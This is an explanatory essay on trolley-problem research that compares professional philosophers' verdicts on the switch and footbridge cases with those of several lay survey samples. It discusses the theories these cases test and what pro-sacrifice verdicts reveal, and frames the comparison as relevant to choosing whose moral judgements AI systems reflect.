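# How philosophers and the public judge sacrificial dilemmas, and what the difference means for AI values

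## The switch and footbridge cases and the theories they test

A sacrificial dilemma is an imagined case in which the only way to save several people is an act that kills someone else. Moral philosophers have argued about such cases, usually involving a runaway tram or trolley, since the late 1960s, and psychologists have put them to the general public for more than two decades. Professional philosophers and laypeople (people without advanced training in philosophy) answer somewhat differently, and there are several rival explanations for the difference. AI developers have to decide whose moral judgements their systems should reflect, and whether philosophers' judgements deserve extra weight depends partly on where those judgements come from.

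### The three cases

In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people who cannot get off the track in time. A bystander is standing next to a switch. If she throws it, the trolley will turn onto a side track and kill one person trapped there. If she does nothing, the five will die.

In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge over the track, between the trolley and the five. Only a very heavy weight in the trolley's path will stop it, and the only one within reach is a large man leaning over the railing. If she pushes him off, the trolley will kill him and stop before it reaches the five.

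The loop case is like the switch case, except that the side track rejoins the main one, so a diverted trolley would still reach the five if nothing stood in its way. The five survive only because the trolley hits the one person on the side track, whose body is big enough to stop it.

A pro-sacrifice verdict, in any of these cases, is the answer that the bystander should or may kill the one to save the five. The term describes only the answer, since many people who give it are not utilitarians. Most people give it in the switch case and are much less willing to give it in the footbridge case. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues found that people in every country they studied judged sacrifice most acceptable in the switch case, less acceptable in the loop case and least acceptable in the footbridge case.

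### Foot's tram driver and Thomson's bystander

The British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) introduced the tram case in an article about abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, where she compared it with another case. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can steer only from one narrow track onto another, with five men working on one and a single man on the other. In the second, a mob will kill five hostages unless a judge produces a culprit for a crime, and he can satisfy the mob only by framing an innocent man and executing him. In both cases one death would save five people, but Foot thought that the driver should plainly steer towards the one man, and that most people would be appalled if the judge framed an innocent man.

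Foot explained the difference by arguing that people have negative duties not to injure others and positive duties to help them, and that the negative duties are generally stricter. The driver will injure someone whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can, whereas the judge could help only by injuring someone. Foot did not claim that it is always wrong to injure one person for the sake of many.

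In *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976), Judith Jarvis Thomson named the puzzle and found a gap in Foot's answer. In her version, the driver has just died of shock, and a passenger, Frank, can turn the trolley. Like the judge, Frank must choose between killing one person and letting five die, so by Foot's reasoning he may not turn it. But Thomson expected that anyone who would allow the driver to turn the trolley would allow Frank to do so too. The footbridge case comes from the same article, according to Lillehammer in the 2023 essay collection *The Trolley Problem*.

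In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) gave the cases the form most people now know. She replaced the passenger with a bystander, who has no responsibility for the trolley. For contrast, she described a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy young man for his organs. Everyone she asked thought this would be wrong.

An obvious suggestion, rooted in Kant, is that the surgeon uses his victim merely as a means and the bystander does not. Thomson turned this into a test by asking whether the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished just before the agent acted. The surgeon could not, so he needs his victim, but the bystander could still save the five by turning the trolley. She then built the loop case to show that the test is too simple. On the loop, the five die if the one person vanishes, so the bystander needs him as much as the surgeon needs his victim.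 Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference, and concluded that the bystander may turn the trolley there too.

Thomson's own solution appealed to rights. The bystander makes an existing threat fall on fewer people, by means that do not themselves infringe any serious right of the person who dies. Turning a trolley onto a track does not wrong the man standing there if it somehow misses him, whereas toppling a man off a bridge wrongs him even if he lands unhurt. She defended a special exemption for redirecting threats because it fitted the verdicts, though she admitted that she did not find it clear why there should be one.

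More than twenty years later, Thomson, who did more than any other philosopher to shape the switch case, changed her mind about it. In a student summary from Oxford University Press, her new argument adds a third option, in which the bystander turns the trolley onto a track where it will kill the bystander instead. Choosing this would be admirable but not morally required. It is not acceptable, though, to make someone else bear the sacrifice for a good deed when one could bear it oneself. And if turning the trolley onto the one person is wrong when the third option exists, Thomson argued, it is also wrong when it does not. This last step looks like the weak one, because someone could agree that it is unfair to impose on a stranger a sacrifice one could have made oneself, yet deny that this has any bearing on a bystander who cannot make it. William FitzPatrick, in Lillehammer's collection,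 argues that Thomson should have kept her earlier view.

### Means, side effects and personal force

Awad and colleagues identify two differences between the switch and footbridge cases. In the footbridge case, the one person's death is a means of saving the five, while in the switch case it is a foreseen side effect. Also, only the footbridge case requires personal force, a push against the victim's body.

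The difference between means and side effects is much the older idea. It is the core of the doctrine of double effect, which tradition traces to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. Under this doctrine it is sometimes permissible to cause, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to aim at either as a goal or as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a standard version with four conditions:

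- The act is in itself good or at least indifferent.
- The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- The good at stake is weighty enough to justify allowing the bad effect.

Turning the trolley in the switch case seems to meet all four conditions. Pushing the man fails the third, because the trolley stops only by hitting him. Foot illustrated the difference with two examples. If the man on the side track found a foothold and survived, the tram driver would not get down and kill him with a crowbar, whereas a judge who could not hang his victim would have to kill him another way.

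Foot nevertheless rejected the doctrine as an explanation because of a hospital case. Staff could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but this would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom they cannot move. His death would be only a side effect, of no use to anyone. The doctrine therefore implies that making the gas is no worse than withholding a scarce drug from one patient to treat five. Foot thought it was clearly worse, and that her own distinction between injuring and helping explained why.

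Philosophers also have trouble saying what counts as a means. In the footbridge case, the man's body stops the trolley, not his death, so the bystander could perhaps plead that she intended only to put him in the way. Foot had already mocked this plea with an example in which trapped cavers dynamite a fat man stuck in the cave mouth and say they only meant to blow him into small pieces. But it is hard to state a rule that excludes the plea. The encyclopedia's entry calls this the problem of closeness and reports no clear resolution. It also describes a repair by Warren Quinn, who asked whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something that serves the agent's purpose. This test distinguishes the two cases because only the man on the footbridge is involved in that way.

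Personal force is harder to defend as a moral consideration. Thomson imagined a case in which the man is leaning on a low handrail and the bystander need only wobble it to make him fall. She thought this no less wrong than shoving him. Her claim is about what is right, however, and people might react to a shove even if shoving has no moral importance. *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases*, a set of teaching notes on moral psychology, distinguishes the question of why the driver may turn the trolley when the surgeon may not operate from the question of what determines people's judgements about these cases. Thomson was concerned only with the first question, whereas surveys and experiments bear directly on the second.

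The loop case separates the two features, because the bystander needs the one person's body but never touches him. If people cared only about means, one would expect them to judge it like the footbridge case, and if they cared only about force, like the switch case. They place it in between, which suggests that both features count, though Awad and colleagues add that many people find it hard to decide whether the death on the loop is intended.

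### What the moral theories imply

Consequentialism is the family of theories on which an act's consequences alone make it right or wrong. Utilitarianism is the form that requires people to maximise total well-being, counting everyone equally. If the stories leave out no other consequences, it requires turning the trolley in the switch and loop cases and pushing the man in the footbridge case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* points out that the surgeon, too, would have to kill the healthy patient. Critics treat this as evidence against the theory, though a utilitarian can reply that it is a reason to doubt the intuition that the killing is wrong.

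Deontology is the family of theories on which some acts, such as using a person as a means, can be wrong even when they bring the best outcome. Most deontologists condemn pushing the man, but they disagree about the switch case. Frances Kamm holds that turning the trolley is permissible and Helen Frowe that it is required, while Thomson eventually came to think it wrong. Elizabeth Anscombe, who upheld a strict version of double effect, denied that the doctrine gives permission to turn the trolley. She did not even accept that a doctor with a scarce drug must save five patients rather than one who needs the whole dose, since the doctor does not owe the drug to any of the five. So a pro-sacrifice verdict in the switch case is very weak evidence of which theory someone holds, and a verdict in the footbridge case is much better evidence.

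Virtue ethics starts from character. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), when someone needs help, a utilitarian will point to the good that helping would do, a deontologist to a moral rule, and a virtue ethicist to the fact that helping would be charitable or benevolent. Liezl van Zyl's *Virtue ethics and the trolley problem* (2023) gives two reasons why this approach is poorly suited to sacrificial dilemmas. Virtue ethicists reject universal rules that sort acts into permissible and impermissible, and the cases are poor tests of character because they exclude many of the ways a good person could stand out. Van Zyl's shorter article *The Trolley Problem* (2022) argues that a virtuous bystander with seconds to decide might turn the trolley to save the five, or might hold back so as not to harm the one. Its answer about the footbridge is firm, because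 pushing the man would not occur to such a person.

### Three questions that sound alike

People who write about these cases ask different questions. Greene, in *Moral Dilemmas and the "Trolley Problem"*, asks whether it is morally permissible to turn the trolley. Edmonds (2014), in *Would You Kill the Fat Man?*, asks what you should do. In other versions, the question is what you would do. A person can give different answers to these questions without being confused.

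Thomson's position in 1985 is the clearest example. She held that the bystander may turn the trolley but does not have to. She took seriously the unease some people feel about turning it even though they think it permissible, because the bystander sacrifices the one man's life for a rescue he never volunteered for, and so perhaps does him a wrong, though a permissible one. Someone with this view says that turning the trolley is permissible but can deny that one ought to turn it. If the only options are "switch" and "don't switch", neither quite fits this view, so we can't predict which one that person will choose. The view is not eccentric, although Edmonds believes that most people regard turning the trolley as obligatory.

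Anyone who thinks that one ought to turn the trolley is committed to thinking it permissible, but not vice versa. The same group of consistent people should therefore give at least as many pro-sacrifice verdicts when asked what is "permissible" as when asked what one "ought" to do. If philosophers answer one question and laypeople the other, part of any gap between them may come from the wording alone.

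The answer to "Would you do it?" is a prediction, so it isn't tied to the answers to the other two questions in the same way. A convinced utilitarian may doubt that she could bring herself to push anyone, and a man who thinks pushing is wrong may admit that he would do it if his daughter were among the five.

### Why philosophers might judge differently

If philosophers and the public still differ when the wording is the same, training, self-selection or reflection might explain why. Studying philosophy may change people's verdicts, either by giving them skill or by teaching them accepted answers. People who become and remain philosophers may have judged differently from the start. Or philosophers may think more before answering, as anyone could.

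How much weight philosophers' verdicts deserve depends on why they differ from the public's. If philosophers are more skilled at judging these cases, other people have a reason to defer to them, as they defer to a doctor reading an X-ray. If philosophers have learned the accepted answers in their field, those answers are worth only as much as the arguments behind them, and a survey of a thousand philosophers might be recording the influence of a few teachers. If the profession mainly attracts people of a certain temperament, a majority of philosophers is no better evidence than a majority of any other self-selected group, unless there is a separate reason to think that the temperament makes for good judgement. And if the difference comes from reflection, laypeople don't need to defer to philosophers, because they could be given the time and encouragement to think the cases through themselves.

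## How philosophers' answers compare with the public's

The best count of philosophers' verdicts on the switch and footbridge cases comes from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which the team behind PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, sent to several thousand academic philosophers. There are many counts for the public, but none is closely comparable with the survey. Researchers have given laypeople different texts, questions and answer options, and the share who accept pushing the man ranges from about 10% to about 50%.

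### The philosophers

In Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US, the survey team wrote to the regular faculty of every philosophy department they knew of that had at least four members and taught a bachelor's degree. In other countries they wrote to philosophers in similar departments who had published in English. Of the 7,685 people they contacted, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey in October and November 2020. Both trolley cases were among the 40 questions that everyone received, so the results don't depend on who chose to answer the optional ones.

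The questions were very short. For the switch case, philosophers read "five straight ahead, one on side track, turn requires switching, what ought one do?" For the footbridge, they read "pushing man off bridge will save five on track below, what ought one do?" The second question does not mention that the man dies, so it works only as a reminder for people who already know the story, as most philosophers do.

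In PhilPapers' results for the switch case (*Trolley problem*), 63.4% of respondents favour switching, 13.3% favour not switching and 23.4% give other answers. In its results for the footbridge case (*Footbridge*), 22.0% favour pushing, 56.0% oppose it and 22.0% give other answers. These figures combine people who accept a view with people who lean towards it, and exclude anyone who skipped the question or did not feel familiar enough with the issue.

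More than a fifth of the respondents, then, did not pick a side in either case. Their answers break down as follows.

| Answer | Switch case | Footbridge case |
|---|---|---|
| Agnostic or undecided | 7.7% | 8.6% |
| There is no fact of the matter | 6.2% | 4.9% |
| The question is too unclear to answer | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| An alternative view | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Something else | 2.2% | 1.8% |

An undecided philosopher might well pick a side if the form required it, but someone who thinks there is no fact of the matter is rejecting the question. Others have a definite view that the two options don't capture. Of the 63 philosophers who gave an alternative view on the switch case, nine used the word "permissible". They may agree with Thomson's 1985 view that turning the trolley is optional. Nine of the 55 alternative views on the footbridge case mention jumping, presumably because these philosophers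 think the bystander should jump instead of pushing someone else, which the one-line question doesn't rule out.

Fewer than a quarter of the invited philosophers took part, so their verdicts might not match the profession's. Specialists in metaphysics, epistemology and related fields took part at about one and a half times the rate expected from their numbers, and women at about three-quarters of the expected rate. The team reweighted the answers by gender and field, which lowered the share for switching from 61.7% to 58.6% and the share for pushing from 21.4% to 20.2%. The starting figures are slightly below the headline ones because they count people who skipped the question or did not know the issue. Gender probably explains part of the fall in support for switching, because about two-thirds of the women favoured it, compared with nearly four-fifths of the men, counting the undecided as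 not favouring it.

The correction matters less than it seems to, because it barely changes the share of philosophers against switching. Among those who picked a side, about 82% favour switching after the correction, compared with 83% before it, and 28% favour pushing in both cases. But reweighting can't remove differences that the team couldn't measure. For instance, philosophers who answer long surveys may like this kind of puzzle more than those who don't.

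Philosophers who specialise in normative ethics, the study of what makes acts right or wrong, draw a slightly sharper distinction between the two cases than other philosophers do. Among those who picked a side, 87.8% of the specialists and 82.1% of the others favoured switching, while 24.2% of the specialists and 29.4% of the others favoured pushing.

### How the two verdicts go together

PhilPapers also reports how the same people answered both questions. Of the 1,401 respondents included, 690 (49%) accept switching but not pushing, 370 (26%) accept both, 334 (24%) accept neither, and 7 accept only pushing.

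Almost all philosophers who would push the man off the footbridge would also turn the trolley, but only about a third of those who would turn the trolley would push the man. Those who would push are therefore mostly a subset of those who would turn the trolley, rather than a separate group with some special reason for pushing.

The 334 are harder to interpret. The table labels its cells "accept" and "reject", and it places 341 people in the cells for rejecting the switch. But only 231 people in the entire survey chose "don't switch", and a handful more rejected switching without endorsing the alternative, so at least a hundred of the 341 must have given some other answer. The likeliest explanation is that the table counts agnostics as rejecting. The survey team gave agnostics a neutral score when calculating correlations, and about 130 philosophers were agnostic about the switch case, roughly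 enough to account for the difference. So it would be a mistake to say that a quarter of philosophers oppose both sacrifices. Some of the 690 may likewise be undecided about pushing rather than against it.

### The public

Awad and colleagues have the largest lay sample, with 70,000 people in 42 countries. They collected it between June 2017 and March 2019 through the "Classic" mode of the Moral Machine, a website they had built to study what self-driving cars should do in unavoidable accidents. This mode showed visitors the switch, loop and footbridge cases in random order. Each case came with a short text, the question "What should the man in blue do?" and pictures of the two possible decisions. Averaged across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case.

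A footbridge figure of 51% is surprisingly high for a case that philosophers have long used as an example of an obviously wrong act. But the site's visitors were not typical of the public. Of the roughly 20,000 who filled in an optional questionnaire, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college. They also leaned to the left and were not very religious. Visitors tended to come because the site had gone viral, and they chose to answer its dilemmas.

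The average also hides large differences between countries. According to the Max Planck Society's *Sacrifice one person in order to save five?* (2020), a summary of the same research, 82% of German participants would turn the trolley and 49% would push the man. In China the figures were 58% and 32%, while in Vietnam 66% would push. Awad and colleagues found that people were more willing to sacrifice the one in countries where it is easier to form new relationships (correlations of 0.67 for the switch case and 0.64 for the footbridge). They suggest that where friends are hard to replace, people avoid opinions that might make them look untrustworthy. If that is right, the answers partly reflect what people feel able to say.

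An older study produced a very different footbridge result. For *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), Hauser, Cushman and colleagues used about 5,000 volunteers who visited their Moral Sense Test website between September 2003 and January 2004, having heard of it through the media, online forums or friends. The volunteers came from 120 countries, mostly English-speaking ones. They judged whether it was "morally permissible" for Denise, a passenger on a runaway train, to turn it onto a side track, or for Frank, on a footbridge, to shove a heavy man into its path. The researchers analysed only the first case each person saw, so earlier cases couldn't affect the answer. Turning the train was judged permissible by 89%, and shoving the man by only 11%.

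In another pair of cases, the agent throws a switch and touches nobody. When the five could survive only if the train hit the one man, as in the loop case, 56% of participants said throwing the switch was permissible, compared with 72% when his death was only a side effect.

Not all of these volunteers were strictly laypeople. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) ran a related study on the same website, and a quarter of their participants had some formal education in moral philosophy. If studying philosophy changes people's verdicts, a sample like this will understate the difference between philosophers and untrained people.

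The most recent figures come from Japan, where Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) tested 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 for *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*. All of them had taken part in the group's earlier research, which recruited the students through university noticeboards and classroom announcements, and the older people by random sampling from the official register of residents. Each participant read the cases aloud from a screen and rated how appropriate the sacrifice was on a six-point scale with no midpoint. In the switch case, 64.6% rated it appropriate, compared with 26.9% in the footbridge case. The two age groups did not differ significantly.

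With only 130 people, sampling error alone gives a range of about 56% to 73% for the switch case and 19% to 35% for the footbridge. Random sampling also does less to make this sample representative, because the older participants had already joined one study and agreed to come back for another.

Awad and colleagues describe an earlier survey of random samples of 1,000 people each in the United States, Russia and China. In all three cases, Chinese participants were less willing than the others to accept the sacrifice. The survey did not reproduce a difference between Russians and English speakers that a smaller study had reported, which suggests that a gap between two groups of volunteers can disappear when the groups are sampled randomly.

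### Putting the figures side by side

Only the lay participants had to pick a side, so the philosophers' figures need adjusting before the two groups can be compared. The simplest way is to drop the philosophers' other answers. Among the philosophers who picked a side, 83% were for switching (1,101 for, 231 against) and 28% were for pushing (382 for, 975 against).

| Group | How they came to take part | What they judged | Switch | Footbridge |
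|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers (PhilPapers) | Email invitation to the profession | What one ought to do | 83% | 28% |
| Awad and colleagues | Chose to visit a website | What the man should do | 81% | 51% |
| Hauser and colleagues | Chose to visit a website | Whether it is permissible | 89% | 11% |
| Tamura and colleagues | Invitation to earlier participants, with payment | Whether it is appropriate | 65% | 27% |

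If we drop the other answers, we assume that the philosophers who gave them would have split as the rest did. We can avoid this assumption by calculating the extremes. If all of these philosophers had opposed the sacrifice, 63% of philosophers would favour switching and 22% would favour pushing. If all of them had favoured it, the figures would be about 87% and 44%. The figures for a forced choice lie within these ranges, unless having to choose would also change the minds of philosophers who did pick a side.

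In the switch case, Awad and colleagues' figure of 81% is well inside the philosophers' range and very close to the adjusted figure of 83%. The Japanese participants were less willing than philosophers to turn the trolley, and if the adjusted figure is about right, the gap is too large for sampling error to explain. The 2003 volunteers were slightly more willing than philosophers, as one would expect, since they were asked only whether turning the trolley was permissible.

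Philosophers are less willing to push on the footbridge than the Moral Machine's visitors, but more willing than Hauser and colleagues' 2003 volunteers. Between 22% and 44% of philosophers would push, depending on how the undecided, sceptical and dissatisfied are counted, compared with 51% of the visitors and 11% of the volunteers. Philosophers are about as willing to push as the Japanese participants.

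So we can't tell from these surveys whether philosophers are more or less willing than the public to push the man, because the answer depends on which lay sample we use. Comparing philosophers only with the Moral Machine sample would suggest that philosophy goes with respect for the victim's rights, while using only the older study would suggest that it goes with a greater focus on the number of lives saved.

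From one case to the other, support falls by 55 percentage points among philosophers, 30 among the Moral Machine's visitors, 38 among the Japanese participants and 78 among the volunteers of 2003. So philosophers are neither unusually sensitive nor unusually insensitive to whatever separates the two cases.

### The case that the gap is a product of measurement

A sceptic could go further and say that the apparent gap between philosophers and the public comes entirely from differences between the questionnaires. The best evidence for this is that two lay samples, both made up of website volunteers, differ by 40 points on the footbridge dilemma. If wording, answer options, recruitment and perhaps the passage of time can produce that large a difference among laypeople, it seems rash to attribute the 23-point difference between philosophers and the Moral Machine's visitors to philosophy.

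The 2003 volunteers were more willing than the Moral Machine's visitors to turn the trolley, but much less willing to push the man. A general difference in willingness to sacrifice one person for others can't explain both results, so something about the footbridge case in particular, or how people read it, must have differed.

Differences in wording may well explain the gap. The Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes an experiment that compared the conventional way of presenting a dilemma, which leaves some consequences unstated, with a version that spelled out every consequence of every option. The odds that people would choose to sacrifice one person to save five were nearly 20 times greater with the full version. Bringing philosophers from 28% up to 51% would take only a 2.7-fold increase in the odds. The Moral Machine's text is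 close to the full version. It describes what will happen to both the one and the five if the man in blue pushes, although readers must infer that the large person survives if he doesn't. The philosophers' one-line question leaves out almost all of the consequences.

That is a strong argument, but a good reply is that the one-line question gives almost no detail because philosophers already know the consequences. Spelling them out helps people who would otherwise overlook something, and someone who has taught the footbridge case for ten years has probably not overlooked the five people on the track. If philosophers in effect already know what the full version would tell them, then 28% reflects their fully informed view, and comparing it with the Moral Machine's figure is fairer than it looks. Nobody can settle this without giving philosophers the longer text, but the extra detail would probably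 change their answers much less than it changes those of people new to the case.

The available options may also affect people's judgments. In *When killing the heavy man seems right*, Wiegmann and Meyer tested the philosopher Peter Unger's suggestion that adding options to the footbridge case makes people more favourable to pushing. They found no significant effect with Unger's own materials, but with adapted ones people became more likely to prefer pushing to doing nothing. Neither the philosophers nor the Moral Machine's visitors were shown extra options, so this can't directly explain the difference between them. Some philosophers did, however, raise the option of jumping themselves. The Moral Machine's text ruled this out by stating that the man in blue is too light to slow the trolley. A philosopher who would rather jump than push might choose either answer after learning that jumping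 wouldn't work.

The choice between "ought", "should" and "permissible" explains little of the difference between philosophers' answers and the public's. "Ought" and "should" are close to synonyms, so the Moral Machine's visitors and the philosophers answered nearly the same question. The volunteers of 2003 judged whether the act was "permissible", which is easier to say yes to. If the survey had asked philosophers that question and they had answered consistently, the 22% could only have gone up, which would have widened the gap between them and the volunteers.

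Age is the most serious worry about who took part. Most of the Moral Machine's visitors who gave their details were under 32, while more of the philosophers were born in the 1970s than in any other decade. Awad and colleagues cite research showing that acceptance of sacrifice in cases like the footbridge has risen steadily over the past few decades, reaching 45% to 60% among people born after 1990. On that evidence, 51% is roughly what we would expect from young people, whether or not they have any connection to philosophy. The same trend might explain part of the increase since 2003.

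Two findings count against relying too heavily on age. The philosophers' survey lists the views that correlate most strongly with year of birth, down to fairly weak correlations of 0.11, and pushing the man is not on the list. Younger and older people in the Japanese study also did not differ significantly, though that study was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Age may matter for the public but not for philosophers, in which case the gap between older philosophers and older laypeople would be smaller than the overall figures suggest, or might be reversed.

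Other differences in who took part do little to explain the gap. Men made up 75% of the Moral Machine's visitors who gave their details and about 79% of the philosophers who stated their gender, so an excess of men on one side can't explain it. More than half of the philosophers worked in the United States, and American visitors to the Moral Machine were among the Westerners most willing to accept sacrifice, so comparing American philosophers with American visitors would probably show a wider gap in the footbridge case.

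The sceptic can also point out that many people don't hold their verdicts very firmly. After participants gave their first answers, Tamura and colleagues showed each of them a counterargument written by ChatGPT, and 32% then reversed their verdict on the switch case and 37% on the footbridge. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing a counterargument, so some of these people might have changed their minds anyway. Even so, when about a third of a sample can reverse their verdict after reading one short argument, a difference of a few percentage points between two surveys is not worth explaining. The order of the two cases can also shift people's answers, and the surveys handled order differently.

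### What survives

Philosophers and respondents in every lay sample are much more willing to turn the trolley than to push the man. No plausible adjustment for wording or missing answers reverses this order. Philosophers' training and prior dispositions have not led most of them to treat the two sacrifices as equivalent, as a strict utilitarian would.

There is no good evidence of a large gap between philosophers and the public in the switch case, so any distinctively philosophical verdict would have to be in the footbridge case. Philosophers are about as willing to turn the trolley as visitors to the Moral Machine. Only one lay sample was much less willing, and it was small and came from a different country from most of the philosophers.

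There, some difference between philosophers and the Moral Machine's visitors would probably remain if both groups had to pick a side. It would be at least 7 points and more likely around 20. But the philosophers are middle-aged academics, while the visitors are mostly young, mostly male and enjoy online puzzles, so it's doubtful how much of the difference has to do with philosophy. The opposite difference, between philosophers in 2020 and volunteers in 2003, is at least 11 points and remains after the correction for wording, but the 17 years between the two surveys might explain it.

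A fair test would give both groups the same text at the same time. *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* describes an experiment of this kind, which gave laypeople and expert moral philosophers the footbridge case and versions with extra options. It starts from the premise that most people in both groups think pushing is wrong. Three of the four footbridge figures here agree with that, and only the Moral Machine's is hard to reconcile with it. But the two majorities could still differ in size, with, for example, 72% of philosophers and 60% of laypeople against pushing. A gap of that size, in either direction, is compatible with all of these surveys' results.

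## Support for utilitarianism and verdicts on related cases

Philosophers who accept consequentialism are much more willing than other philosophers to push the man off the footbridge, although about half of them don't say that one ought to. Most laypeople have no moral theory to report, so researchers have tested indirectly whether those who would push are thinking like utilitarians, and the evidence suggests that many are not.

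### Philosophers' moral theories

The 2020 survey asked philosophers about three families of moral theory and let them endorse more than one. PhilPeople, the online directory of philosophers that hosts the survey, gives the totals in its *Survey Results*.

| Theory | Accept or lean towards it | Accept or lean towards it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
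| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |

No theory comes close to a majority. About 15% of respondents endorsed a combination of theories, and a few dozen others wrote in pluralism or particularism (skepticism that morality rests on general principles). The survey had no question that named utilitarianism, but presumably well below 30% of philosophers are utilitarians, because a consequentialist may value things other than well-being or give some people's well-being extra weight.

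Reweighting the answers by gender and field lowers support for consequentialism by only about one percentage point and raises support for virtue ethics by about two. Specialists in normative ethics lean toward deontology more often than their colleagues do (48.7% against 37.2%, excluding people who endorsed none of the three theories). They are also slightly less willing to push, which is consistent with that leaning.

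Some of the respondents had also answered the first PhilPapers survey in 2009, so the survey team could track how their views had changed. The share of them who accepted only consequentialism fell from 29.4% to 23.7%, and the share who would turn the trolley fell from 74.8% to 67.4%. On the survey team's preferred measure, which allows for a general rise in answers outside the main options, the move towards not switching was this group's largest shift on any question the two surveys shared. We can't tell from these figures why these philosophers changed their minds, but another decade in the profession did not make them more willing to sacrifice the one.

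### How theory and verdict go together

Philosophers who accept consequentialism are more likely to favour the push. The correlation is 0.42, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it is one of the stronger links between two answers in the survey. Of the 1,327 philosophers in PhilPeople's breakdown, 482 accept or lean towards consequentialism, and 48% of them (230) would push, compared with 14% (115) of the other 845.

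The link with the switch case appears weaker, with a correlation of about 0.28. On the most likely reading of PhilPeople's figures, 89% of consequentialists and 67% of everyone else would turn the trolley. A weaker link would be unsurprising, since deontologists disagree about the switch case.

More surprisingly, 252 of the 482 consequentialists did not favour pushing, though their theory seems to require it. Some were probably undecided, but only about 150 philosophers in the whole survey were agnostic about the footbridge. Even if all of those were consequentialists, about a hundred other consequentialists would still have rejected the push.

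Several things could explain that hundred. About three in ten of the philosophers who endorse consequentialism also endorse a rival theory, and some of the hundred may have relied on the rival theory when judging whether to push the man. Others may be rule consequentialists, who ask which rules would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them, and a rule against killing bystanders could well be one of them. Others may have considered consequences that the one-line question leaves open, such as the chance that the man's body fails to stop the trolley. We can't tell from the survey how common each of these explanations is.

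Conversely, one in three of the philosophers who would push does not endorse consequentialism. Even among philosophers, then, inferring someone's moral theory from their verdict will often give the wrong answer.

### Why a layperson's verdict does not reveal a theory

In *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, the psychologist Paul Conway and the philosopher Guy Kahane both deny that a pro-sacrifice verdict shows that the person giving it is a utilitarian of sorts, although psychologists long called such verdicts "utilitarian judgements". They disagree about how much sacrificial dilemmas are worth studying. Conway uses them in experiments, and Kahane has criticised the way psychologists use them.

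Conway accepts that the verdicts of trained philosophers track their ethical theories. He cites the answers of 273 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy, among whom consequentialists endorsed sacrifice more often than deontologists or virtue ethicists did. He also cites two studies by Nick Byrd in which philosophers who preferred consequentialism to deontology were more likely to turn the trolley. But it doesn't follow that a layperson who endorses sacrifice does so for a consequentialist's reasons. Conway compares the decision to choosing between a house and an apartment. People weigh cost, size and how much they like each place, so picking the apartment doesn't show that they are applying a principle of apartment living.

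People with more psychopathic traits are more willing to accept sacrificing one person to save several. This is the most awkward finding for the older interpretation, because it would be odd to conclude that these people care more than others about everyone's welfare. A simpler explanation is that harming someone bothers them less. Someone who says yes in the footbridge case may have strong concern for the five or weak concern for the one, and the verdict alone is not enough to tell which.

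Conway and Bertram Gawronski tried to separate the two with a method known as process dissociation. They give people two kinds of dilemma. In the ordinary kind, harming someone brings about the best outcome. In the other kind it does not, so a person who cares about outcomes and a person who recoils from harm should both refuse. The model supposes that concern for outcomes decides a person's answer with probability U, and that when it doesn't, aversion to harm leads her to refuse with probability D. This gives two equations:

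- Refusal rate when the harm does not bring the best outcome = U + (1 − U) × D
- Refusal rate when the harm does bring the best outcome = (1 − U) × D

The difference between the two rates is U, and dividing the second rate by 1 − U gives D.

Suppose Anna and Ben each refuse 40% of the sacrifices in ordinary dilemmas. Anna refuses 90% of the harms that do not bring the best outcome, while Ben refuses 60%. Anna's U is then 0.5 and her D is 0.8, while Ben's U is 0.2 and his D is 0.5. Anna cares more than Ben about outcomes and is also more averse to harming people, but they would get the same score on a survey containing only ordinary dilemmas.

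According to Conway, people with antisocial traits are more like Ben than Anna, except that they also accept more of the ordinary sacrifices. They are less averse to harm and, to a smaller extent, less concerned about outcomes. People who attach great importance to being moral score high on both aversion to harm and concern for outcomes, and the two largely cancel out in ordinary dilemmas. A later model by Gawronski and colleagues also separately measures a general reluctance to act, which can look like a moral objection when the sacrifice requires action.

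The results of these methods depend on the assumptions of the model. Process dissociation, for example, assumes that aversion to harm affects a person's answer only when concern for outcomes has not already determined it. One could doubt that people think in that order. But the basic point about Anna and Ben needs only the difference in raw refusal rates, which doesn't depend on a model.

Kahane objects that the dilemmas don't test whether people accept the large sacrifices utilitarians think they should make to help strangers, such as giving away most of their income. Someone's willingness to push a man off a footbridge is little or no evidence of her willingness to do that. He also doubts that psychologists have explained what people are doing when they think hard and then endorse a sacrifice. Presumably they aren't working out that five is more than one, since that takes little thought.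 If they are only overcoming a strong feeling against the act, it is still unclear whether they should.

Conway replies that the verdicts are still worth studying because people face choices with the same structure in real life, such as how a hospital with too few resources should treat its patients. Kahane accepts that such choices matter but wonders why anyone would study them through runaway trolleys. He points out that a doctor who actively killed a patient to save five others would be committing murder.

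They do not really disagree on the narrower question of what a pro-sacrifice verdict shows about a layperson's moral theory. The Moral Machine's visitors were more willing than philosophers to push the man, but this does not mean that they are more utilitarian as a group.

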